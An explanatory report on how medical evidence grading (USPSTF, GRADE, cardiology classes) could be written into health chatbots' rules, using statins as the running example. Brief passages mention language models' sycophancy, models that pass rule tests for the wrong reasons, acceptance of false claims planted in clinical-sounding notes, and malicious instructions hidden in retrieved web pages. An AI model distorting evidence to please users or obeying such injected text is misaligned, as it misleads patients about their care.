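# Writing Medical Evidence Standards into the Rules of Health Chatbots

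## What guidelines, evidence grades and chatbot rules are

Medical evidence standards are the methods that doctors and health agencies use to rate how well research supports a claim and decide how firmly to recommend a treatment. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude follow separate rules, written by their developers, about how to answer. Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots about their health. The facts in an answer may all be correct, but the advice may still sound more or less certain than the research justifies.

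People often ask whether a healthy person should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to avoid a first heart attack or stroke. A chatbot could answer "do it", "most people do it", "experts differ" or "nobody knows". The right answer depends on who is asking and on what researchers have found about people like them.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel on preventive care, sorts people by age, risk factors such as smoking or high blood pressure, and estimated chance of a cardiovascular event in the next ten years. USPSTF's *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) recommends that a 60-year-old smoker with a ten-year risk of 12% start a statin (grade B), which is close to "do it". At a risk of 8% the grade drops to C, meaning clinicians should offer the drug selectively, so "most people do it" would overstate the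 advice. For anyone aged 76 or older, the grade in USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* is I, for insufficient evidence, so "nobody knows" was a fair answer in 2022. "Experts differ" was also a fair answer for many people, because the Task Force's advice was less aggressive than that of the American College of Cardiology, according to McKnight's, a trade publication on the care of older people.

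"Nobody knows" is now out of date. The STAREE trial randomly assigned 9,971 people aged 70 or over, all without cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia, to a daily statin or a placebo. According to The Medical Letter's *Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* (2026), cardiovascular events occurred at a rate of 10.9 per 1,000 people per year on the drug and 15.5 on the placebo. This is a 30% reduction in relative risk and an absolute difference of 4.6 events per 1,000 people per year, or about 27 per 1,000 over the typical follow-up of 5.9 years. At that rate, 37 people have to take the drug for about six years for one of them to avoid an event.

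The avoided events were mostly non-fatal. Cardiovascular deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did survival free of dementia and lasting physical disability. Muscle, liver and diabetes-related problems were more common on the drug. A chatbot that tells a healthy 78-year-old "nobody knows" is repeating a grade that predates a large trial on the question. Recommending the drug because of the 30% figure alone would ignore the rest of the results. The Medical Letter concludes that doctor and patient can reasonably decide together.

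### Guidelines and the bodies that issue them

The Task Force's statin advice is a clinical practice guideline, a document in which an expert body reviews evidence and recommends what to do for a group of patients. Guideline bodies, the organisations that issue these documents, include government task forces, health agencies and medical societies. They often work jointly, and eleven US organisations put their names to the 2026 guideline on blood fats that The Medical Letter cites.

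Each recommendation applies only to a particular group of patients. The Task Force wrote its statin advice for people with no history of cardiovascular disease, so the advice does not cover someone who has already had a heart attack. A chatbot therefore needs the user's age and medical history to determine which recommendation applies, if any.

Guidelines are not laws, so a doctor may depart from one for good reason and a patient may decline what it recommends. The Task Force's 2022 summary for clinicians says its recommendations are independent of the US government and should not be read as the health department's official position. However, the Task Force decides which preventive care US patients receive free of charge, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026). Kovac's *RFK, Jr. is turning his attention to another vital health advisory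 group* (2026) likewise says its guidance bears on what health insurance should cover.

That influence attracts political attention. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court affirmed the authority of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, over the panel. In September 2026 Kennedy, who had also removed its chair and vice chair, named eight new members to its 16 seats. Reuters reported that the panel had not met for a year by then. A person writing chatbot rules cannot treat "the Task Force recommends" as a fixed standard, because a guideline body's membership changes and its advice can stand unrevised for years while researchers publish new trials.

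### Truth, certainty and strength

In conversation, it is easy to confuse three separate things: whether a claim is true, how certain the evidence for it is, and how strongly a panel recommends acting on it.

Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that the true effect of a treatment is close to the estimate. It can change even though the effect does not. In 2022 the Task Force did not have enough evidence to judge whether a statin lowers the risk of a non-fatal heart attack in healthy 78-year-olds, and STAREE gave doctors better evidence. An I grade therefore does not mean that a treatment fails. The Task Force uses it when evidence is "lacking, of poor quality, or conflicting", in the wording that Medical Xpress (2016) reproduced from an earlier version of the statin guideline. A chatbot that turns an I grade into "statins don't work after 75" is reporting a conclusion the Task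 Force did not reach.

Strength of recommendation is how sure a panel is that following its advice does more good than harm. Good evidence does not always lead to a strong recommendation, because a panel can be quite certain that a benefit is small. The C grade, for example, means "at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small", according to Medical Xpress. The Task Force also claimed moderate certainty for people at higher risk, who get the B, in its 2022 text carried by the cardiology magazine DAIC (2022). The panel was about equally sure in both cases, so the grades differ in how much the drug helps rather than in how good the evidence is.

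An evidence grade is a label that shows how well supported a recommendation or claim is. Guideline bodies use different grading systems. The Task Force expresses its judgement as a single letter, while GRADE, the most widely used method, gives two ratings. It rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and the recommendation as strong or conditional. A conditional recommendation suits most patients, but many informed patients could reasonably decline it. The phrase "most people do it" fits a conditional recommendation, provided the chatbot adds that declining is also reasonable. With odds of one in 37 over six years, two sensible people of 78 could choose differently.

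### How a company sets a chatbot's behaviour

A behavioural rule is a written instruction on how a chatbot should respond in a given kind of situation. For example, a simple rule could require the chatbot to tell the user when a guideline body has found the evidence insufficient, without presenting this as proof that the treatment fails. Getting a chatbot to follow such a rule is harder than writing it, and a company can work on that at several layers.

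The deepest layer is training. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns patterns from a large body of text, and the company then trains it further towards the kinds of answer it wants. For health, OpenAI relies on doctors to define a good answer. More than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 sample answers, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), and their feedback becomes rubrics, lists of scored criteria that researchers use to mark the model's answers. Every product built on a model carries over what the model learned in training. But nobody can edit one of the model's habits as they would edit a line of text, and its knowledge stops when training ends. A model that finished training before STAREE came out may well have learned the I grade for people over 75, but it cannot have learned the STAREE result that made that grade out of date.

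Some companies also publish a document describing how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it contains a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults, and users and the businesses building on the model can override only the defaults. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it directly in training, where Claude writes practice conversations and ranks possible answers based on it. Anthropic may add more specific guidelines on particular matters, including medical advice.

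Both companies acknowledge that their models may not always behave as their documents describe. Anthropic asks readers to keep in mind a "gap between intention and reality". OpenAI explains that training may lag behind a change in the text, may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that learned to say "the evidence is insufficient" whenever a question mentioned both statins and old age would have passed any test of the rule in 2022 but would fail the same test now.

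A business that builds on another company's model usually instructs it through the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. A hospital could add the rule about insufficient evidence there and change it within a day, but the rule would apply only in the hospital's own product. Users can add instructions too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a product in which they can tell the chatbot to avoid sensitive topics or frame its responses differently. When instructions conflict, the Model Spec ranks them by authority, so the level at which a company places a rule on evidence affects whether the chatbot follows it.

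Retrieval means fetching documents while answering, so that the model relies on supplied text as well as what it learned in training. It is the obvious remedy for the STAREE problem. OpenAI told Axios that its GPT-5 models were more likely than earlier ones to look up the latest research and to hedge (*40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, 2026). The documents can also be the user's own, and since July 2026 people in the US have been able to let ChatGPT draw on their medical records.

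Text supplied to a chatbot can also be misleading. OpenAI warns in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that a record may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking. Digital Health Insights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) describes a worse problem found in research, where language models tended to accept false health claims, especially when the claims appeared in what sounded like a real clinical note. Retrieval therefore needs its own rules about which documents to trust.

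Finally, a company can check the chatbot's answers. OpenAI runs automated monitors over live health conversations to look for possible factual errors. In June 2026 it reported that the share of answers with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. The figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not report the share itself. A monitor for factual errors might also miss an answer that gets every fact right but gives its advice too strongly or too weakly.

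### Who asks, and which product answers

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January. In *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), also published in January, OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people did so each day and that healthcare made up over 5% of all messages. Microsoft counts 50 million consumer health questions a day across its Copilot products, according to Digital Health Insights.

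These are the companies' own counts, and outsiders can only partly check them. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a year of ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026, from a panel of Americans who had agreed to share them. Of 3.4 million conversations, 10.2% were mainly about health and medicine, more than for any of the other 27 subjects, and 49% of the people had at least one conversation that touched on health. Including every conversation with some health content, even emotional support, raises the share of conversations to 22%. These volunteers may differ from other users. Estimates of the health share therefore range from 5% to 22%, depending on whether one counts messages or conversations and how broadly one defines health, and even the lowest share means billions of messages a week.

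Three kinds of product receive these questions. General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, answer questions on any subject. Consumer health products, such as Health in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Health, add features such as links to personal records. Tools for clinicians, such as ChatGPT for Clinicians, help professionals with research and documentation, so rule writers can assume that users know what a C grade is. Companies are also starting to build models only for medicine. Microsoft is training one with the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, according to CNN's *People are flooding AI chatbots with health questions* (2026).

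People use chatbots for health outside the products and purposes that companies intend. When OpenAI tested a separate health space inside ChatGPT, more than 70% of the health conversations of people with access took place outside it. Evidence rules that applied only in that space would have missed most of these conversations. OpenAI said at launch that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) lists self-diagnosis among the reasons US adults gave for using chatbots in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey. Nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful, which measures their satisfaction rather than the information's accuracy.

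### The three hard cases

A chatbot's rules are easiest to write when the evidence is good, guideline bodies agree and the patient wants what they recommend. The statin question shows how quickly a conversation reaches a point where not all of these conditions hold.

Sometimes the evidence is weak or missing, as it was for statins in people over 75 until the STAREE trial. The user still has to decide whether to take the drug, and being told that nobody knows does not help much. A chatbot does harm if it guesses confidently, but if it only says "ask your doctor", the user may be no better informed than before.

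Guideline bodies also disagree. If a cardiology society recommends statins more readily than the Task Force does, a chatbot can follow one body's recommendation, report both or try to explain the difference. Following one without mentioning the other is simplest, but it hides from the user that the question is open.

The patient may also want something else. A 60-year-old at high risk may refuse the statin that the Task Force recommends, while a 45-year-old at low risk may insist on one. Such behaviour is common, and almost half of the patients in STAREE stopped taking the drug within five years. A preference can be a good reason to depart from a conditional recommendation, but it doesn't change how certain the evidence is. Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, so a chatbot trying to respect the user's choice may distort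 the facts to fit it.

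## How GRADE rates evidence and recommendations

Medical bodies once graded evidence in many ways, which made their guidelines hard to compare. In 2000 a group of methodologists began collaborating informally to develop a common method, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 120 organisations from over 20 countries now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*.

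Raters first judge the certainty of the evidence, and a panel then decides the strength of the recommendation. Over 20 years, guidance on how to do this spread across many papers. In 2025, Gordon Guyatt, a professor at McMaster University in Canada, and other GRADE methodologists published Core GRADE, a seven-part series in the medical journal BMJ that reduces the method to its essentials.

### The question, the outcomes and the threshold

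Raters start with a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) explain this structure in the first paper of the series. For example, raters could work with "In adults aged 40 to 75 without cardiovascular disease, does a daily statin prevent more heart attacks than a placebo?" but not with "Are statins good for you?", which is too vague to rate.

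The panel then lists the outcomes that matter to patients, including harms, and sorts them into "critical" and "important but not critical". Raters judge each outcome separately, because the same trials may give good evidence about heart attacks and poor evidence about a rare side effect. If the panel needs one overall rating to support a recommendation, it takes the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. Calling a poorly studied side effect critical can therefore lower the overall rating.

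The Working Group now defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies "on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range", so raters also have to choose the threshold or range. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds. A rater can assess whether the treatment has any effect, or whether the effect is bigger than the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients perceive as important.

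To answer the second question, raters need absolute effects, because the same relative reduction can help different numbers of people. A drug that halves a risk spares one person in 100 if the risk is 2%, and 20 in 100 if it is 40%.

### Where the rating starts and what lowers it

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Trials assign treatment at random, so the groups should be alike in other respects. Observational studies start at low certainty because people who choose a treatment often differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of the difference. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* reproduces the GRADE Working Group's definitions of the certainty levels. "High" means that raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially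 different. At low certainty the true effect may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty it probably is.

*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons for lowering a rating: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias.

Risk of bias comes from flaws in how researchers ran a study. Raters check, for example, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug, and how many patients dropped out before the researchers could measure the result. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tells raters to label each study as low or high risk and see which kind dominates the pooled result. If high-risk studies carry more than roughly 55% to 65% of the statistical weight, raters usually lower the certainty.

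If there are enough sound studies, raters compare their results with those of the flawed ones. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day in the three trials at low risk of bias and by 4.4 days in the six at high risk. The reviewers used only the sound trials and did not lower the rating. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers would have used all the trials without lowering the rating, because the flaws apparently hadn't distorted the results.

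Raters lower the certainty for inconsistency when studies reach different results that nobody can explain. Indirectness, the subject of *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), means that the studies don't quite match the question. Trials in 60-year-olds are indirect evidence for a 78-year-old, and trials that measured cholesterol are indirect evidence about heart attacks.

Imprecision means that the studies leave too wide a range of possible effects. Researchers show this range with a 95% confidence interval, and raters lower the certainty if the interval crosses their threshold. In the pneumonia trials, corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. A rater asking whether the drugs prevent any deaths doesn't lower the rating, because the whole interval shows a benefit. But if the smallest important difference is 10 deaths per 1,000 rather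 than 5, the interval crosses it and the rater lowers the rating. Raters can therefore rate the same trials differently depending on a value judgement about how many deaths matter. When an interval stretches from an important benefit to an important harm, raters usually lower the certainty by two levels.

Publication bias arises when unfavourable results go unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 presented as positive and three that were not.

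Raters rarely have access to unpublished trials, so they look for indirect signs of publication bias. They become suspicious when all the trials are small and industry paid for most of them. They can also plot each study's result against its size to see whether small studies with unfavourable results seem to be missing. But other things can produce the same pattern, so raters only call publication bias "undetected" or "strongly suspected".

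### What raises the rating

Raters can also move well-conducted observational evidence up. One reason is a large effect, which hidden differences between groups are unlikely to explain fully. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering a move of one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who sleep on their backs, which justifies moving the evidence up one level.

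Another reason is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect. Such a gradient can be misleading. Several studies once found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to get pancreatic cancer, but the real cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The third reason applies when any remaining bias would have worked against the result. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the rest, the true benefit is probably larger than the study found. Core GRADE leaves this reason out, although the GRADE Working Group requires authors to consider it before they claim to have used GRADE.

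Some treatments work so obviously that nobody has run even a formal observational study of them. Guyatt and colleagues cite adrenaline for anaphylactic shock and insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Evidence about harms can also be strong without a comparison group. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 went to hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. Bowels rarely perforate on their own, so this is high-certainty evidence that the procedure caused the perforations. A chatbot rule that rated evidence as weak whenever there was no randomised trial would get all of these cases wrong.

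### From certainty to strength

*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) has panels first consider the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary and matter most when a panel is advising on a whole population. Earlier guidance gave cost more prominence, and *GRADE guidelines 15 going from evidence to recommendation* (2013) included resource use among the four main factors.

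The panel then chooses a direction, for or against, and a strength, strong or conditional. Strength depends on what informed patients would choose. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, say a strong recommendation is right when a panel believes all or almost all of them would make the same choice. Their example is taking folate before and during pregnancy. It prevents severe birth defects, costs little and has no proven side effects, so hardly anyone who understood this would refuse.

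Andrews and colleagues use chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer as an example of a conditional recommendation. Most women would choose it, but a substantial number would decide that a small gain in survival doesn't justify the side effects.

With a strong recommendation, a doctor can spend less time on the decision and more on helping the patient carry it out. With a conditional one, the doctor needs to find out what the patient cares about and explain what each choice would involve. Health systems can also use strong recommendations to measure the quality of care. They shouldn't judge quality by how many patients follow a conditional recommendation, but they can check whether doctors informed patients properly.

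Conditional recommendations are also called "weak", which has led readers to confuse a weak recommendation with weak evidence. A panel may have excellent evidence and still make a conditional recommendation if the benefits and harms are nearly equal. Low-certainty evidence, however, leads to conditional recommendations in all but special circumstances.

Values can even reverse a recommendation. Two panels in the same guideline project used the same trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug that also prevents blood clots. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes, while the panel on blocked limb arteries recommended aspirin because it placed a high value on avoiding large costs for small gains. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate because each panel stated its values. A chatbot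 that reported only the recommendations would make the panels seem to disagree about the evidence.

### One drug, three grades

The Task Force uses its own method, but its statin recommendation contains most of the information a GRADE panel would need. The Task Force reviewed 22 trials in people without cardiovascular disease, with an average follow-up of 3.3 years. Its pooled results were as follows:

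| Outcome | Trials (participants) | Relative risk (95% interval) | Fewer per 1,000 people on a statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cardiovascular event | 15 (74,390) | 0.72 (0.64 to 0.81) | 12.8 |
| Heart attack | 12 (76,498) | 0.67 (0.60 to 0.75) | 8.9 |
| Stroke | 15 (76,610) | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.90) | 3.9 |
| Death from any cause | 18 (85,816) | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | 3.5 |
| Cardiovascular death | 12 (75,138) | 0.91 (0.81 to 1.02) | 1.3 |

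A relative risk of 0.67 means that statins prevented a third of heart attacks. In absolute terms, that is about nine heart attacks for every 1,000 people who took them. The confidence interval for cardiovascular death includes 1, the value for no effect, so a rater would lower the certainty for that outcome even though the estimate is almost the same as for death from any cause.

The trials found no increase in muscle pain and no overall increase in diabetes. One trial of a high-dose statin did find more diabetes (3.0% against 2.4%), but only in people who already had risk factors for it. The Task Force concluded that harms in people aged 40 to 75 are small at most.

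The relative benefit didn't seem to vary with age, sex or risk factors, although data on people over 75 were scarce. The grades for people under 76 differ because their starting risks differ. Suppose a statin cuts cardiovascular events by 28% over ten years, as it did in the trials, which were shorter. A ten-year risk of 12% would fall to about 8.6%, so one person in 30 would avoid an event. A risk of 8% would fall to about 5.8%, so one person in 45 would avoid an event. The Task Force gave statins a B for people with a risk of 10% or more, for whom it called the net benefit "at least moderate", and a C for those between 7.5% and 10%, for whom it called the net benefit "at least small".

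The line between the two grades is imprecise in practice. USPSTF warns that the calculator it suggests for estimating risk overestimates it in many populations and may underestimate it in disadvantaged communities. A person with a calculated risk of 11% could easily belong in the C group.

The Task Force had very little evidence on statins for people aged 76 or older. Only one trial, PROSPER, had participants with an average age of 75. Among its 3,239 participants without cardiovascular disease, the relative risk of a cardiovascular event was 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.14, so the true effect could have been a worthwhile benefit or a modest harm. A second trial reported results for people aged 75 and over, but the participants knew which treatment they were getting, researchers lost track of many of them, and many in the comparison group took statins.

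A GRADE rater would have rated this evidence down for imprecision and risk of bias, or, if using the trials in younger people instead, for indirectness. The certainty would probably have been low or very low. A GRADE panel could still have made a conditional recommendation, because Andrews and colleagues encourage panels to offer one wherever possible so that readers are not left without guidance. The Task Force issued an I statement and made no recommendation either way.

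The 2022 statin grades still appear to stand, even though the STAREE trial has since provided much better evidence on older people. The Task Force met on 19 and 20 November 2026, its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) lists sessions on cervical cancer, alcohol, perinatal depression and lifestyle counselling, but none on statins.

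The American cardiology societies' earlier guidelines recommended statins from a ten-year risk of 7.5%. Their 2026 guideline recommends drug treatment from 5% and suggests considering it from 3%, according to Levin-Scherz's *New guidelines expand use of drugs to lower cholesterol* (2026). It adds 21.5 million people to those who should take a statin, bringing the total to 56.6% of US adults aged 30 to 79, according to UPMC's *New statin guidelines expand eligibility for U.S. adults* (2026). The cardiology societies now recommend treatment for someone with a risk of 6%, while the Task Force issues no grade at that risk.

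### Why the labels do not translate

The labels in the three systems describe different things, so a chatbot would not reliably convert between them with a table in which, say, a Task Force B grade equals a strong recommendation.

| System | What raters judge | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Certainty for each outcome, and separately the strength of the recommendation | High, moderate, low, very low; strong or conditional, for or against |
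| Task Force | Certainty and size of the net benefit, combined | A, B, C, D, I |
| American cardiology societies | Strength of the recommendation, and separately the type and quality of evidence | Class 1, 2a, 2b, 3; level A, B, C |

The Task Force gives an A when it is highly certain that a service has a substantial net benefit. A B means either high certainty of a moderate net benefit or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one. A D means the Task Force recommends against the service, and C and I mean the same as they do for statins. In the cardiology system, class 1 is a firm recommendation, class 2a means the treatment is reasonable, and class 2b means it might be reasonable. Class 3 covers treatments that have no benefit or cause harm. Level A means good evidence from several trials, and level C means limited data or expert opinion.

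The letter A can mislead because its meaning varies between systems. The Task Force uses it for a firm recommendation to offer a service, but in cardiology, level A describes only the evidence. A treatment can have level A evidence and still be class 3 if good trials have shown that it doesn't work. A chatbot that retrieved "level A" and told the user that the treatment had the highest rating could be recommending something useless.

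Words like "moderate" can be misread too. In its statin statement, the Task Force calls the evidence that statins prevent cardiovascular events "convincing", but it has only "moderate certainty" about the net benefit after weighing harms. GRADE raters apply "moderate" to single outcomes. A chatbot that interpreted the Task Force's phrase in the GRADE sense would understate the strength of the evidence on heart attacks.

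Some Task Force grades have no exact counterpart in GRADE. The nearest GRADE result to an I statement is low or very low certainty, but GRADE panels usually still make a conditional recommendation in that case. The C grade resembles a conditional recommendation, since both allow for the patient's preferences. However, a conditional recommendation implies that most informed people would accept the treatment, while the Task Force tells clinicians to offer statins selectively under a C grade.

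The B grade for statins is the hardest to translate into GRADE's categories. Under GRADE, the recommendation would be strong only if almost everyone with a 12% risk would want to take a daily pill for a one-in-30 chance of avoiding an event over ten years. Some people would not, and the Task Force adds the condition that the patient agrees. Whether B corresponds to "strong" or "conditional" depends on how many people would decline, which can't be inferred from the grade.

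The Task Force and GRADE panels also treat cost differently. Insurers must cover services with an A or B grade at no cost to the patient, and the Task Force has a long-standing policy of keeping cost out of its grades, according to AcademyHealth. A GRADE panel may consider cost, so it could recommend against an expensive drug that the Task Force would give a B. A chatbot should therefore keep the original label, name the system it comes from, and explain what the label means in that system.

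### How well raters agree

Two trained raters can follow every step of GRADE and still reach different ratings, partly because they judge bias in individual studies differently. Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research, publishes RoB 2, a widely used tool for judging bias in randomised trials. Guyatt and colleagues report that studies have found low agreement between people using it. Research on ROBINS-I, a similar tool for observational studies, found that teams often used its first version incorrectly and misunderstood its questions.

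Review teams also differ in how many serious flaws they require before rating a study as having a high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that required one flaw, another that required two and a third that required three. A study with two flaws would be high risk in the first two reviews and low risk in the third. They think a threshold of one or two flaws is reasonable and anything higher is questionable, but they see no way to settle the matter because that would require knowing how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias. They write, "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know."

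To address this, they want reviewers to state which standard they used and why. They also favour ROBUST-RCT, a newer and simpler tool, although few people have experience with it yet.

Reviewers can disagree about one study without changing the final rating, because the study may carry little weight in the pooled result. Such disagreement matters most at the border between moderate and low certainty, because a panel can normally make a strong recommendation when certainty is moderate but not when it is low. A chatbot's rules should treat a rating near that border as a judgment that other reviewers might not share.

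### Criticisms and replies

GRADE's own developers are among those who complain that it has become too complicated. Guyatt (2025), in *Why Core GRADE is needed*, acknowledges that the many papers on GRADE left users with outdated, poorly organised guidance. The Working Group has also simplified some of its terms. In *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (2025), it dropped a way of classifying thresholds that had confused some users.

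Core GRADE is a serious answer to this complaint, but it has created a new difficulty. The Working Group has not formally endorsed Core GRADE and discourages modified versions of GRADE in general. According to Cochrane (2025), the group's official source is now the GRADE Book, which makes major changes to the method. Two guidelines described as using GRADE may therefore have been written under somewhat different instructions.

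*Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that other critics question whether randomised trials should start with a higher rating than observational studies. Guyatt and colleagues reply that observational studies can never fully rule out hidden differences between groups, and that raters can raise strong observational evidence to moderate or even high. They also allow raters to use ROBINS-I, which accounts for hidden differences when each study is judged, so observational evidence doesn't need to start with a low rating. Both methods should lead to the same final rating.

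*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a BMJ reader's letter responding to the Core GRADE series, raises the more basic objection that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies instead of examining them rigorously. The Core GRADE instructions do require raters to examine each study for bias. But when all the trials in a set have serious flaws, the rating may drop by only one level, to moderate certainty, which is enough to support a strong recommendation.

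GRADE is also misused. The GRADE Working Group cites a 2020 study by Dixon and colleagues, which found that US guideline developers applied the criteria for proper use of GRADE inconsistently. To prevent confusion between differing versions of GRADE, the group also publishes minimum requirements, which it updated in May 2023. Authors who say they used GRADE must consider every reason for raising or lowering a rating, rate each important outcome separately and show how they appraised the evidence. Anyone choosing guidelines for a chatbot can check that a guideline meets these requirements before trusting its claim to have used GRADE.

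## What the published rules of chatbots say about medical evidence

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Each company has decided for itself how much to tell its models about medicine. The companies have written mostly about caution, honesty and helpfulness, and very little about the quality of evidence.

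The documents also change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and a fifth followed on 29 October 2026. The newest edition, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that this edition drops most of the style rules and keeps most of the others as defaults.

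Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The wording of individual rules may still have changed, so anyone relying on one should check the current edition. The rules on medical advice, uncertainty and balance described below come from the 2025 editions of the Model Spec. Anthropic's constitution dates from January 2026.

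### Informing without advising

OpenAI's main rule on medicine is titled "Provide information without giving regulated advice". On medical, legal and financial questions, the model should give users the information they need, make its limitations clear and suggest a professional where appropriate. The rule was already in the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* goes through section by section.

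In OpenAI's example, a user keeps getting dizzy when standing up and asks what could be causing it. In the good answer, the model names a likely cause, a drop in blood pressure on standing, and explains it. In the bad answer, the model replies that it cannot give medical advice and refers the user to a professional. OpenAI evidently doesn't count naming a probable diagnosis as regulated advice, so the rule is more permissive than its title suggests.

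The example shows a model when to help, but not how firmly to word a recommendation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This older example has the same problem, since few doctors would dispute that low blood pressure can cause dizziness. A harder example would be a 50-year-old asking about statins at a ten-year risk of 6%, where the cardiology societies recommend treatment and the Task Force issues no grade. A model could follow OpenAI's rule while mentioning only one of these bodies, or neither.

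OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The levels, from highest to lowest, are root, system, developer, user and guideline, and nobody outside OpenAI can override the top two. The rule on regulated advice is a developer-level default, so a business that builds on the model can explicitly replace it, but a user can't. For example, a hospital could allow more direct answers in a tool for its doctors, but a patient using ChatGPT at home could not get them just by asking.

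The same ranking applies to guidelines that a chatbot looks up. Text that a model fetches or a user quotes has no authority by default, so the model should treat "start a statin" on a retrieved page as information to assess, not an order to pass on. This protects users from malicious instructions hidden in web pages. In October 2025 OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes give relevant tool results implicit authority if that fits what the user wants. Neither provision establishes whether a Task Force recommendation deserves more trust than a clinic's marketing page.

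OpenAI makes one firmer commitment for its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. It says people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", which presumably includes the warning signs of a heart attack. OpenAI encourages other businesses to follow this principle but doesn't require it.

### Uncertainty and balance

OpenAI lists wrong medication doses as an example of an "execution error", where the model understands the task but carries it out badly. Its suggested remedies include expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. Under a separate rule, the model should express uncertainty when that uncertainty would, or should, affect what the user does, and should be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences.

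This is a sensible test for medicine. A 78-year-old deciding whether to take a statin would probably want to know how good the evidence is, so the model should mention it. But the rule is mainly about the limits of the model's knowledge, while certainty of evidence is about the limits of the research. "I'm not sure whether statins help at your age" could mean that the model can't recall the Task Force's grade, or that it can and the grade is I, for insufficient evidence. Looking up the guideline would resolve the uncertainty only in the first case.

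The October 2026 edition seems to have the same focus. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as including being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. The August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That should help when a user begins, "Since statins don't work after 75...", because the model has a reason to correct the premise before answering.

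OpenAI also adjusts its models' style without changing the Spec. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's models, to reduce unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Both changes could improve health answers, since users tend to skip boilerplate warnings and a flat assertion can overstate the evidence. But a model that has learned to leave out caveats may also leave out "this rests on low-certainty evidence", which looks much like one, unless its trainers teach it the difference.

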